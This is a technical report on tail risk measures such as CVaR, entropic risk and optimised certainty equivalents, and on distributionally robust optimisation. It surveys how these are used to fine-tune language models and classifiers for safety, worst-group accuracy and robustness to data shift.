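The entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, is sensitive to the stakes. With $\gamma = 1$, the system above has a risk of −0.72, which is below a cap of 0. If we triple the stakes, the risk rises to 0.05, and at ten times the stakes it is 7.0.

Machine learning papers often call this measure tilted risk, because training on it tilts the weights towards examples with large losses. Example $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma \ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss. In a batch of 100 where one example has a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0, that example gets 60% of the weight at $\gamma = 1$ and less than 2% at $\gamma = 0.1$. Unlike CVaR, tilted risk gives every example some weight. But if very large losses are common enough, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$ is infinite for every $\gamma > 0$,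 and the measure cannot rank models with such losses. The parameter $\gamma$ also has no plain interpretation like "the worst tenth of cases".

CVaR and entropic risk are both instances of a formula that Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced in 1986, the optimised certainty equivalent:

$$\rho_g(L) = \inf_m \big\{\, m + \mathbb{E}[g(L-m)] \,\big\}.$$

Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, interpret $m$ as an amount the decision maker pays in advance and $L - m$ as the part of the loss that this payment doesn't cover. The function $g$ penalises the uncovered part, and the choice of $g$ determines the measure. This function is convex, with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(x) \ge x$, so the penalty is at least as large as the uncovered loss.

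| Penalty $g(x)$ | Resulting measure | What it ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | expected loss | all spread around the average |
| $\max(x,0)/(1-\alpha)$ | CVaR | reductions in losses below the VaR |
| $(e^{\gamma x}-1)/\gamma$ | entropic risk | nothing entirely, but small losses count for little |
| $x + \kappa x^2$ | mean plus $\kappa$ times the variance | whether a deviation is good or bad, in the variance term |

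Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero confirms the entropic row. It gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma(L-m)}] = 1$, so $m = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$. At this value of $m$ the penalty term is zero, which leaves only $m$.

### Dominance over a reference model

Each of these measures needs a level, a threshold or a penalty. A developer can avoid the choice by comparing the new model with an existing one at every rank:

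$$\mathrm{VaR}_u(L_{\text{new}}) \le \mathrm{VaR}_u(L_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. If it holds, the new model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given loss threshold, and it is at least as safe under every monotone, law-invariant risk measure. The condition does not limit the absolute level of risk, so a model that dominates a very risky reference can still be very risky.

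It also leaves many pairs of models unranked. For example, model A loses 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, while model B always loses 5.01. B has the larger loss at ranks up to 0.95 and the smaller loss above that, so neither dominates.

Chittepu and colleagues therefore relax the condition in their training method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). They require the model to beat the reference by a weighted margin $\kappa$:

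$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(\mathrm{VaR}_u(L_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{VaR}_u(L_{\text{new}}),\,0\big)\,du \ge \kappa.$$

If $w$ is the weight function of a spectral risk measure and the new model is no worse than the reference at any rank, this guarantees a drop of at least $\kappa$ in that measure. The guarantee fails if the new model is worse at some ranks, because the formula counts only the ranks where it is better. Suppose the reference always has a loss of 0, while the new model has a loss of −20 in nine cases out of ten and 200 in the tenth. With uniform weights the margin is 18, which meets a requirement of 10, yet the new model is worse both on average and in the tail. In their general bound, Chittepu and colleagues subtract the amount by which the new model is worse, which they expect training to shrink towards zero. Concentrating the weights on the upper ranks also reduces the problem,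 because improvements in mild cases can then no longer supply the margin.

### How CVaR becomes a training objective

By definition, CVaR depends on the VaR, which moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this obstacle with the formula from the start of the report, in which CVaR is the minimum over a threshold $v$ of

$$F(v) = v + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-v,\,0)\big].$$

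Raising $v$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ shows why the formula holds. The first term goes up by $\varepsilon$. The second goes down by $\varepsilon\,P(L>v)/(1-\alpha)$, because each loss above $v$ now exceeds it by $\varepsilon$ less. The two changes cancel when $P(L>v) = 1-\alpha$, which is when $v$ equals the VaR. Since $F$ is convex in $v$, this is the minimum. The cases above $v$ then make up a share $1-\alpha$, so the second term is their average excess over $v$. Adding $v$ gives their average loss, which is the CVaR.

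The argument assumes that no large group of cases shares the same loss, but the formula also works when one does. For model A at level 0.9, $F(0) = 50$, $F(10) = 55$ and $F(-10) = 140$. The minimum is 50, which is the correct value.

The threshold is now just one more number to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising $F$ over the decision and the threshold together gives the decision with the lowest CVaR, with its VaR as a by-product. They had investment portfolios in mind, but the decision can equally be a model's parameters $\theta$. With $n$ training examples, the objective is

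$$\min_{\theta,\,v}\;\; v + \frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(\ell_i(\theta) - v,\,0\big).$$

Each training step then has three parts:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Raise $v$ if more than a share $1-\alpha$ of the losses exceed it, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Change $\theta$ to reduce the losses above $v$, giving each of those examples a weight of $1/(n(1-\alpha))$ and the others a weight of zero.

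Because of the third part, few examples contribute to the gradient. In a batch of 256 at $\alpha = 0.9$, about 26 examples contribute, each with ten times its usual weight. At $\alpha = 0.99$, only two or three contribute, each with a hundred times its usual weight. The direction of each step therefore depends heavily on which examples are in the batch. The developer needs a batch ten or a hundred times as large to average over as many contributing examples as ordinary training does.

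Developers cannot differentiate a harm score through sampled text, so for language models they usually use a policy gradient, which makes each sampled output more or less probable according to its score. Under the CVaR objective, an output's penalty is the amount by which its harm score exceeds the threshold $v$, divided by $1-\alpha$. The penalty is therefore zero for outputs below the threshold and small for those just above it.

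Optimising the threshold can also be harder than the convexity of $F$ suggests. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer an image generator while it is sampling, without changing its parameters. Their objective blends the mean and CVaR and adds a penalty for straying from the original generator. The objective is convex in $v$ for any fixed sampling rule, but if they use the best rule for each $v$, the resulting curve can have several local minima. They add a quadratic term to restore convexity and then search along the curve. Blending the mean with CVaR also has the practical advantage of keeping some weight on outputs outside the tail.

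### What happened in language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied tail training to GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are tiny by present standards. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward model, and used ready-made classifiers as the reward models. In one task, the language model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. In two others, it continued online comments or web text, and a toxicity classifier rewarded harmless text.

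In each round of their method, the model writes a batch of outputs, and the update uses only those with the lowest returns, without using the threshold $v$. A model trained only on its worst outputs may never learn what good ones look like, so Chaudhary and colleagues first fine-tuned it on positive or non-toxic text. They then used the full batch in the early rounds and gradually reduced it to the chosen share of worst outputs. The table shows average scores for GPT-2 on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better.

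| Training | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original GPT-2) | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The table's figures are averages over three training runs. On film reviews the runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for risk-averse RLHF. For the "tail" in this table, Chaudhary and colleagues selected the worst prompts rather than the worst outputs, so it isn't the tail of the loss distribution. The gain is in the average response to those prompts, and a model could improve that average while still producing the occasional terrible response.

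They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text poorly, but did not measure helpfulness. On positive reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 under ordinary RLHF to 47.4 under the risk-averse version. Increasing risk aversion from level 0.6 to level 0.8 raised both the reward, measured as the average sentiment score, from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured harm and helpfulness separately. They trained a cost model for harm and a reward model for helpfulness on human comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. The reference was Qwen2.5-3B after ordinary instruction training. They compared RAD with Safe RLHF, which caps the average cost. To match the two requirements, they set Safe RLHF's cap at −10 and required RAD to improve by a margin of 10 on the reference, whose average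 cost was about 0.

At each step, RAD sorts the costs of sampled outputs into quantiles and compares them with the reference's quantiles. It makes this comparison differentiable by using a smoothed form of optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total transport cost. RAD then gives an output a bonus for the quantiles that its cost stays below.

The cost model classified 55% of the instruction-trained reference's responses to test prompts as safe, and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The last column below comes from a separate test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, in which GPT-4o-mini rated RAD's response as less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful or more harmful.

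| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | HarmBench: less / equal / more harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 97% | lower | 29 / 47 / 25% |
| Exponential | 96% | similar | 28 / 52 / 20% |
| Power, $3u^2$ | 96% | similar | 30 / 49 / 21% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | similar | 25 / 50 / 26% |
| Linear, $2u$ | 94% | lower | 34 / 37 / 29% |
| Uniform | 92% | similar | 38 / 22 / 40% |
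| VaR at 0.9, smoothed | 88% | lower | 40 / 29 / 32% |

Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses than the baselines, but the uniform and VaR versions produced fewer than Safe RLHF. The VaR version also didn't reliably lower its own weighted risk. The CVaR version had a clearly lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as one would expect from a measure that doesn't reward making safe responses even safer.

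RAD and Safe RLHF also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so they differ in more than the constraint. Comparing the RAD versions with each other avoids this problem. Moving from uniform weights to CVaR raised the safe share from 92% to 97%, although the uniform version varied by about 5 points between its three runs. The power and exponential weightings look like the best compromise, because their safe share was almost the same as CVaR's, with no visible loss of helpfulness.

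One fixed level may not suit every use. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the level as an extra input. A small network predicts the threshold $v$ for each prompt and level, and the policy gradient comes from the CVaR formula. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, and conditioning on the level added about 1% more parameters.

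Their objective also defines the tail differently. It takes the CVaR over possible responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues and RAD pool the responses to all prompts. Suppose each failure has a loss of 1, and one system always fails on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails a tenth of the time on every prompt. The pooled CVaR at 0.9 is 1 for both. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 0.1 for the first system and 1 for the second, so this objective is barely affected by a small set of prompts on which the model always fails.

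Liu, Wu and colleagues compared models, each trained at one fixed level, on a harmfulness task. A 7-billion-parameter cost model scored them, with higher scores meaning less harm.

| Model | Average over worst fifth | Average over worst four-fifths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed level 0.9 (cautious) | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed level 0.1 (close to the mean) | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

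Here caution improved the tail without worsening the broader average. On film reviews, it improved the tail but lowered the broader average. Over the worst fifth of outputs, the cautious model's probability of positive sentiment averaged 0.66, compared with 0.29 for the less cautious model. Over the worst four-fifths, it averaged 0.79, compared with 0.89. These review figures are somewhat suspect. The less cautious model's reported average is 0.49 over the worst 40% of outputs and 0.69 over the worst 60%. The fifth of outputs in between would have to average 1.09, which is impossible for a probability, so the two figures cannot describe the same outputs.

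The main results include no separate score for helpfulness. A model that politely refused every request might do very well on the harmfulness task. So only RAD, of the three projects, provides direct evidence of how safety in the tail affects helpfulness, and the effect in RAD depends on the weighting.

### Errors in the harm score

One objection to all these methods is that they control the tail of a score, which can be very different from the tail of harm. In the film reviews, one prompt ended with "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", and the risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This greatly improved the sentiment score, but the review no longer made sense.

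Average-based methods rely on the same score, but a tail measure concentrates its errors along with the harms. Suppose 1% of outputs are severely harmful and the cost model wrongly gives another 2% equally high scores. These mistakes affect 2% of all outputs but make up two-thirds of the highest-scoring 3%, so training at level 0.97 would focus mostly on harmless text. A harm that the cost model misses gets a low score, falls outside the tail and receives no penalty.

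It is better to judge the result with something other than the score used in training. When Chittepu and colleagues did this, the CVaR version's advantage over Safe RLHF shrank to 29% against 25%, well within the variation between runs. The power weighting kept a clearer lead. Liu, Wu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4, rate the safety of responses, and its preferences largely agreed with the cost model's. Both studies still used language models as judges, and these may miss the same problems as the scores they check. For future work, Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest having people rate several responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest ratings.

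### No neutral level

Another objection is that the ranking of two models can depend on $\alpha$, and the data don't determine which $\alpha$ to use. In the earlier comparison, model A has a lower CVaR than the model that always loses 40 when $\alpha$ is below 0.875, and a higher CVaR when $\alpha$ is above it. Choosing 0.9 instead of 0.85 therefore reverses the ranking. Going back to the expected loss doesn't avoid the choice, since the expected loss is CVaR at $\alpha = 0$.

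Convention gives some guidance on which level to use. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels in finance, and Liu, Wu and colleagues report a similar range in energy planning. But they find no accepted procedure for choosing the level in any field, and a level that suits a trading desk won't necessarily suit a chatbot. A developer can instead report results at several levels and see whether the ranking changes. If one model dominates the other, the ranking is the same at every level and the objection no longer matters. For pairs like the one above, the report would at least show at which levels the ranking changes.

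Researchers have also tried to infer a person's level by fitting a CVaR model to the choices that person makes. An adjustable model instead lets each user choose the level. That works if users bear the consequences themselves, but if a lawyer makes a system that advises clients less cautious, the clients bear the risk. To limit this danger, Liu, Wu and colleagues recommend that operators in medicine, law and emergency response restrict the setting to an approved range, which someone must still choose, and log what users select.

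### What each family of measures commits its user to

The choice of a family of risk measures matters as much as the choice of a level. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that the optimised certainty equivalents are the only risk measures that satisfy three axioms together. Two familiar axioms require that a loss that is certain has a risk equal to its amount, and that a loss with the same average but less spread is never riskier. The third axiom is new, and they call it Fair-Coin Compensation.

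Imagine that two institutions must each take on one of two losses, and toss a fair coin to decide who gets which. The coin adds risk, because either of them may end up with the worse loss. Before the toss, they can agree that whoever gets the milder loss will pay the other a fixed sum $a$. The axiom requires that the best choice of $a$ removes the added risk completely. In symbols, with $X$ and $Y$ as the losses and $B$ equal to 1 or 0 depending on the coin,

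$$\inf_a\, \rho\big(B(X+a) + (1-B)(Y-a)\big) = \frac{\rho(X)+\rho(Y)}{2}.$$

CVaR satisfies this, but VaR does not, and an average of two CVaRs can also fail. Suppose one loss is 0 and the other is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A payment of 0.5 removes the added risk under CVaR at 0.5, but a payment of 1 is needed under CVaR at 0.75. If the institutions use the average of the two measures, no single payment removes the added risk under both, and at least 1/6 of added risk remains between them.

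Most spectral measures are not optimised certainty equivalents. Blier-Wong and colleagues show that a monotone, positively homogeneous optimised certainty equivalent must be a blend of the mean and CVaR, with the worst case as the limit of CVaR. Every spectral measure is monotone and positively homogeneous, so these blends are the only spectral measures in the family. The linear weighting $2u$ and the power weighting that did well in RAD are both outside it. A developer who wants these smoother weightings therefore has to track many quantiles, as RAD does, instead of training with a single threshold.

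The coin axiom may not be compelling for AI harms because it assumes that the parties can compensate each other in the same unit as the loss. That assumption is natural for banks, but a hospital cannot pass part of a patient's injury to another hospital.

Within the family, further axioms force a choice between CVaR and entropic risk. Requiring positive homogeneity leaves the blends of mean and CVaR. To leave only CVaR, Blier-Wong and colleagues add an axiom called Prudence, under which a model in effect gets no credit for ever larger gains of ever smaller probability. The mean violates Prudence because a gain of $n$ with probability $1/n$ lowers the expected loss by 1 however large $n$ becomes. As found earlier, the drawback of positive homogeneity is that raising the stakes can never turn an acceptable risk of zero or less into an unacceptable one. Only the worst-case measure avoids this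 drawback, by rejecting every system that can cause any loss.

Entropic risk follows from a different axiom, Fair-Coin Independence. If one loss is less risky than another, it must remain less risky when a fair coin toss mixes each of them with the same third loss. CVaR violates this axiom. At level 0.9, model B has a lower CVaR than model A, 5.01 against 50. Suppose a service sends a random half of its requests to a third model that always loses 1,000. The worst tenth of cases then comes entirely from the third model, so the service's CVaR is 1,000 whether A or B handles the other half. Under entropic risk, the service is still safer with B than with A at any $\gamma$ for which B alone is less risky than A, although the difference is minute.

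## How does a risk measure express robustness to changed data?

Capping the tail of the losses protects users only if the model handles the same kinds of cases after release as before it. The cases often change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a service attracts users from another country. A developer can prepare by choosing a set of distributions that future cases might follow and minimising the highest expected loss over that set. This is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Scarf, who worked out how much stock to order for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

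DRO and coherent risk measures are two descriptions of the same thing. For every coherent measure $\rho$ there is, under mild conditions, a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions such that

$$\rho(L) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[L],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$ is the expected loss if cases follow $Q$. Mathematicians call this the dual representation. For the expected loss, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the original distribution $P$. For the worst-case loss, it contains every distribution over the same cases. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) points out that statisticians knew a version for finitely many cases long before anyone defined coherence.

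### Why the axioms amount to a worst case

It is easy to check that a worst case over any set $\mathcal{Q}$ is coherent. If $L_1$ never exceeds $L_2$, then $\mathbb{E}_Q[L_1] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[L_2]$ for each $Q$, so the highest expectation obeys the same order. Adding $c$ to every loss adds $c$ to every expectation, and doubling every loss doubles them all. For subadditivity, take any $Q$ in the set. Then

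$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_1 + L_2] = \mathbb{E}_Q[L_1] + \mathbb{E}_Q[L_2] \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2).$$

The inequality is often strict, because the distribution that is worst for one loss need not be worst for the other.

The other direction needs a set $\mathcal{Q}$ for a given coherent $\rho$. Suppose there are $n$ possible cases, so that $L$ is a list of $n$ losses. Since $\rho$ is convex, a plane touches its graph at any chosen list $L^0$ and lies on or below the graph everywhere else. In symbols, there are numbers $q_1, \dots, q_n$ such that, for every $L$,

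$$\rho(L) \ge \rho(L^0) + \sum_i q_i\,(L_i - L^0_i).$$

Since $\rho$ is positively homogeneous, setting $L = 0$ and then $L = 2L^0$ in this inequality gives $\rho(L^0) = \sum_i q_i L^0_i$. The inequality then simplifies to $\rho(L) \ge \sum_i q_i L_i$.

It remains to show that the $q_i$ are probabilities. A list with a loss of −1 in case $i$ and 0 elsewhere has a risk of at most 0 by monotonicity, so $-q_i \le 0$. By translation invariance, constant losses of 1 and −1 have risks of 1 and −1, so the $q_i$ sum to one. Collecting these distributions for every $L^0$ gives $\mathcal{Q}$. With infinitely many cases, the Fenchel–Moreau theorem of convex analysis replaces the touching plane. The theorem requires continuity, and according to *Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs* (2016), every coherent measure with finite values is continuous on the usual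 spaces of losses.

### CVaR as a limit on how frequencies change

For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution in which no case becomes more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as likely as it was. At level 0.9, each probability can grow at most tenfold. For example, a model C has losses of 0, 1 and 10 with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so its mean loss is 0.65. The worst distribution assigns the largest loss as much probability as the limit allows, then the next largest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

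| Loss | Original probability | Ten times that | Worst-case probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |

The CVaR is therefore $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$. Averaging the losses in the worst tenth of cases directly gives the same answer, since half of those cases have a loss of 10 and half have a loss of 1.

*Risk-Averse Classification* (Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong, 2018) interprets the dual representation as a guarantee of robustness. If C's CVaR at 0.9 is 5.5, its average loss will stay at or below 5.5 under any change to the data that makes no case more than ten times as frequent. Keeping only the members of a group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases is one such change. CVaR therefore bounds the average loss of every such group, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. The bound can be very loose,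 because the worst tenth of cases may not correspond to any real group.

### Changed frequencies and moved data points

A divergence ball is a smoother alternative to a limit on each probability. It contains every distribution whose total departure from $P$ is at most a radius $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)\Big] \le r.$$

The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which a case's probability changes, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t) = t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$ gives a version of the chi-squared divergence. With the chi-squared version and $r = 0.02$, the worst distribution for model C raises the probability of a loss of 10 from 5% to 9.3% and the expected loss from 0.65 to 1.08.

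The distributions in a divergence ball of this kind differ from $P$ only in how often cases occur. If a kind of case has probability zero under $P$, it has probability zero under every $Q$ in the ball. For example, images from a new scanner might all be slightly brighter than any in the training data. No such ball would then include their distribution, whatever its radius.

A Wasserstein ball does include them if the change is small enough. It puts a price on moving data points: moving a share $m$ of the cases by a distance $d$ costs $md$, and the total cost must not exceed the radius. Moving every image by 0.1 therefore costs as much as moving a tenth of the images by 1. (Limiting how far each input may move, instead of the total, leads to the robustness to altered inputs that a later section covers.)

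Computing the worst case over a Wasserstein ball requires knowing the model's loss on inputs that are not in the data. Two models with identical losses on every test case can therefore have different Wasserstein risks if one model's loss rises steeply just beyond those cases. If the loss never changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance, a shift of Wasserstein distance $d$ raises the expected loss by at most $Kd$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives an error bound for ordinary training with a term of this form. Robust training reduces that term but adds its own penalty. The risk also depends on which distance is chosen. If the distance compares pixels, a rotated scan may be very far from the original even though it shows the same tumour.

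### What each set penalises

The radius and the shape of a set are hard to choose if robustness itself has no measure. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, supply one. They look at how quickly the worst expected loss rises as the set starts to grow from the single distribution $P$. For a set of small radius $r$,

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}(r)} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[L] + g(r)\,S(L).$$

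The factor $g(r)$ is $\sqrt{r}$ for smooth divergences and $r$ for the other sets below. $S(L)$ is the worst-case sensitivity of the expected loss to errors in $P$. Earlier work showed that DRO resembles ordinary training with a penalty. Gotoh and colleagues show that this penalty is $S(L)$, and that under mild conditions $S(L)$ measures the spread of the losses. The formula has the same form as the split of a risk into expectation and deviation, and the shape of the set determines the deviation.

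The table shows the sensitivity of model C and of a model D, which has a loss of 2 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest.

| Set | Worst-case sensitivity | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-squared ball | $\sqrt{2}$ × standard deviation | 3.07 | 0.62 |
| Total variation (sum of all changes in probability) | half the range of losses | 5 | 1 |
| No probability grows by more than a factor $1+r$ | mean minus smallest loss | 0.65 | 1.9 |
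| Share $1-r$ of the mean plus share $r$ of CVaR at 0.9 | CVaR minus mean | 4.85 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein ball | steepest rise in loss per unit of distance | depends on inputs | depends on inputs |

D is less sensitive in three rows and more sensitive in the row with the factor $1+r$. The set in that row corresponds to CVaR at a level just above 0. When $r$ is tiny, the worst distribution takes a little probability from the cases with the smallest loss and spreads it over all the others in proportion to their original probabilities. D's typical loss is 2 above its smallest loss, so this shift raises D's expected loss more than C's. A developer who fears large losses should therefore not use CVaR at a very low level as a mild precaution. A blend of the mean with CVaR at a high level penalises large losses instead.

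Sometimes a set has no effect on the decision. Gotoh and colleagues apply a Wasserstein ball to a shop choosing how much stock to order. The steepest change in cost per unit of demand is the same for every order between the lowest and highest recorded demand. The penalty is therefore the same for all these orders, and over a large range of radii the shop orders what it would have ordered without the ball.

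They recommend choosing the radius by plotting expected loss against sensitivity for several radii, so that a developer can see how much expected loss rises with each gain in robustness. A common alternative is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence, but this method does not take the losses into account.

Gotoh and colleagues also apply their method to CVaR, which a developer estimates from the same uncertain data. For model C, the sensitivity of CVaR at 0.9 to a chi-squared change is 27.7, nine times that of the mean. CVaR protects the average loss against large changes in frequency, but its value depends heavily on how accurately the data reflect how often rare losses occur.

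### When the mix of groups changes

In a subpopulation shift, the proportions of the groups change while the cases within each group stay the same. If group $k$ has an average loss of $L_k$ and its share goes from $\pi_k$ to $\pi'_k$, the expected loss changes by $\sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)L_k$. For the earlier classifier with error rates of 5% and 25%, the overall error rate rises by $0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.08$ if the second group grows from a tenth to half of the population. As *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) notes, the change is zero if all groups have the same loss. Perfect fairness in Williamson and Menon's sense therefore also keeps a model's expected loss constant under this kind of shift.

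If every training example has a group label, a developer can minimise the average loss of the worst group, a method called Group DRO. Its set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of the groups. Without labels, CVaR is a natural substitute because it bounds the average loss of every group above a certain size.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tested how good a substitute it is on four datasets. Waterbirds contains images of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training images, so a network can achieve high average accuracy by relying on the background. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be toxic. The table shows accuracy on the worst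 group.

| Training | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | no | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

CVaR helped noticeably only on CelebA, where it also lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%. Just Train Twice is simpler. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

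Just Train Twice and CVaR both emphasise examples with large losses, but Just Train Twice uses a fixed list of them, while CVaR selects them afresh at every step. On Waterbirds, images from the worst group made up 19% of the fixed list, while their share of the examples CVaR selected varied between 1% and 10% during training. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues updated the list in Just Train Twice every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes.

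CVaR and Just Train Twice both need some group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose settings such as the length of training by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.0% for CVaR and 62.5% for Just Train Twice, below the 72.6% of ordinary training. But a small labelled set was enough for Just Train Twice, which still reached 86.9% with 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

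More recent methods nearly match or outperform Group DRO. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares average worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

| Method | Use of group labels | Average worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | none | 59.1% |
| Just Train Twice | choosing settings | 79.0% |
| XRM with Group DRO | none (infers the groups) | 83.1% |
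| Group DRO | all training examples; choosing settings | 83.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | fitting the last layer; choosing settings | 83.8% |
| ProME | fitting the last layer; choosing settings | 87.0% |

All figures except ProME's come from the methods' original publications, whose set-ups differ, so small differences between them mean little. ProME splits the training examples in half by how clearly the network separates them from the other class, and penalises differences in loss between the halves. It then freezes all but the network's last layer and refits that layer on validation data, weighting each group equally.

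Refitting on fresh data with a few labels seems to matter most. On Waterbirds, removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0% before the refit, but afterwards the two versions scored 90.3% and 90.7%. Refitting on training data instead of validation data gave only 73.8%, perhaps because the smallest training group has 56 images and the network has already fitted them.

Even with group labels, Group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy then fell sharply for most existing methods, including a drop of about 35% for one that had led on the original data. The paper's own method, which allows for changes both within and between groups, held up much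 better. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) applies a similar approach to the Adult census data after a shift in education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ordinary training, 3% for DRO without groups, 56% for Group DRO and 61% for the new method. The last two results overlap given the variation between runs, but DRO without groups clearly failed at every radius the paper tried.

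### When robust training changes nothing

Two theorems help to explain such failures. The first, from Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, concerns the objective. It applies to a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, with a divergence ball as the set of distributions. A classifier with the lowest ordinary error then always has the lowest robust error too, because the worst distribution moves probability from correct cases to mistakes, and how much it can move depends only on the ordinary error rate. For example, CVaR at level 0.9 turns an error rate of 5% into 50% and one of 7% into 70%, so the order of the two classifiers stays the same. At error rates of 10% or more, CVaR is 1 for every classifier and no longer distinguishes between them.

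In practice, developers train on a smooth loss such as the logarithmic loss, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Hu and colleagues show that robust training on a smooth loss still reaches a solution that ordinary training could reach with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without, in general, reducing its mistakes on shifted data. (Regression is different, because there the loss used in training is usually also the one that matters in use.)

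Their remedy is to let only the proportions of known groups change. On the Adult dataset, with the two income classes as groups, they measured the ordinary error rate and the worst error rate over a range of class proportions.

| Training | Ordinary error | Worst error over class proportions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| DRO with a divergence ball | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| DRO over class proportions | 18.7% | 19.1% |

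Over eight datasets, the plain divergence ball lowered the worst error on only two, while DRO over class proportions lowered it on seven.

For small radii $r$ and one common divergence, the worst error over group proportions equals the ordinary error plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the group errors. This is the earlier mean-plus-standard-deviation fairness objective with $\lambda = \sqrt{r}$. The formula holds as long as it doesn't require a negative worst-case weight for any group. Within that range, the objective is a true worst case and therefore monotone. In the earlier example where an improvement raised the objective, $\lambda$ was 1, but the formula holds there only up to $\lambda = 1/3$.

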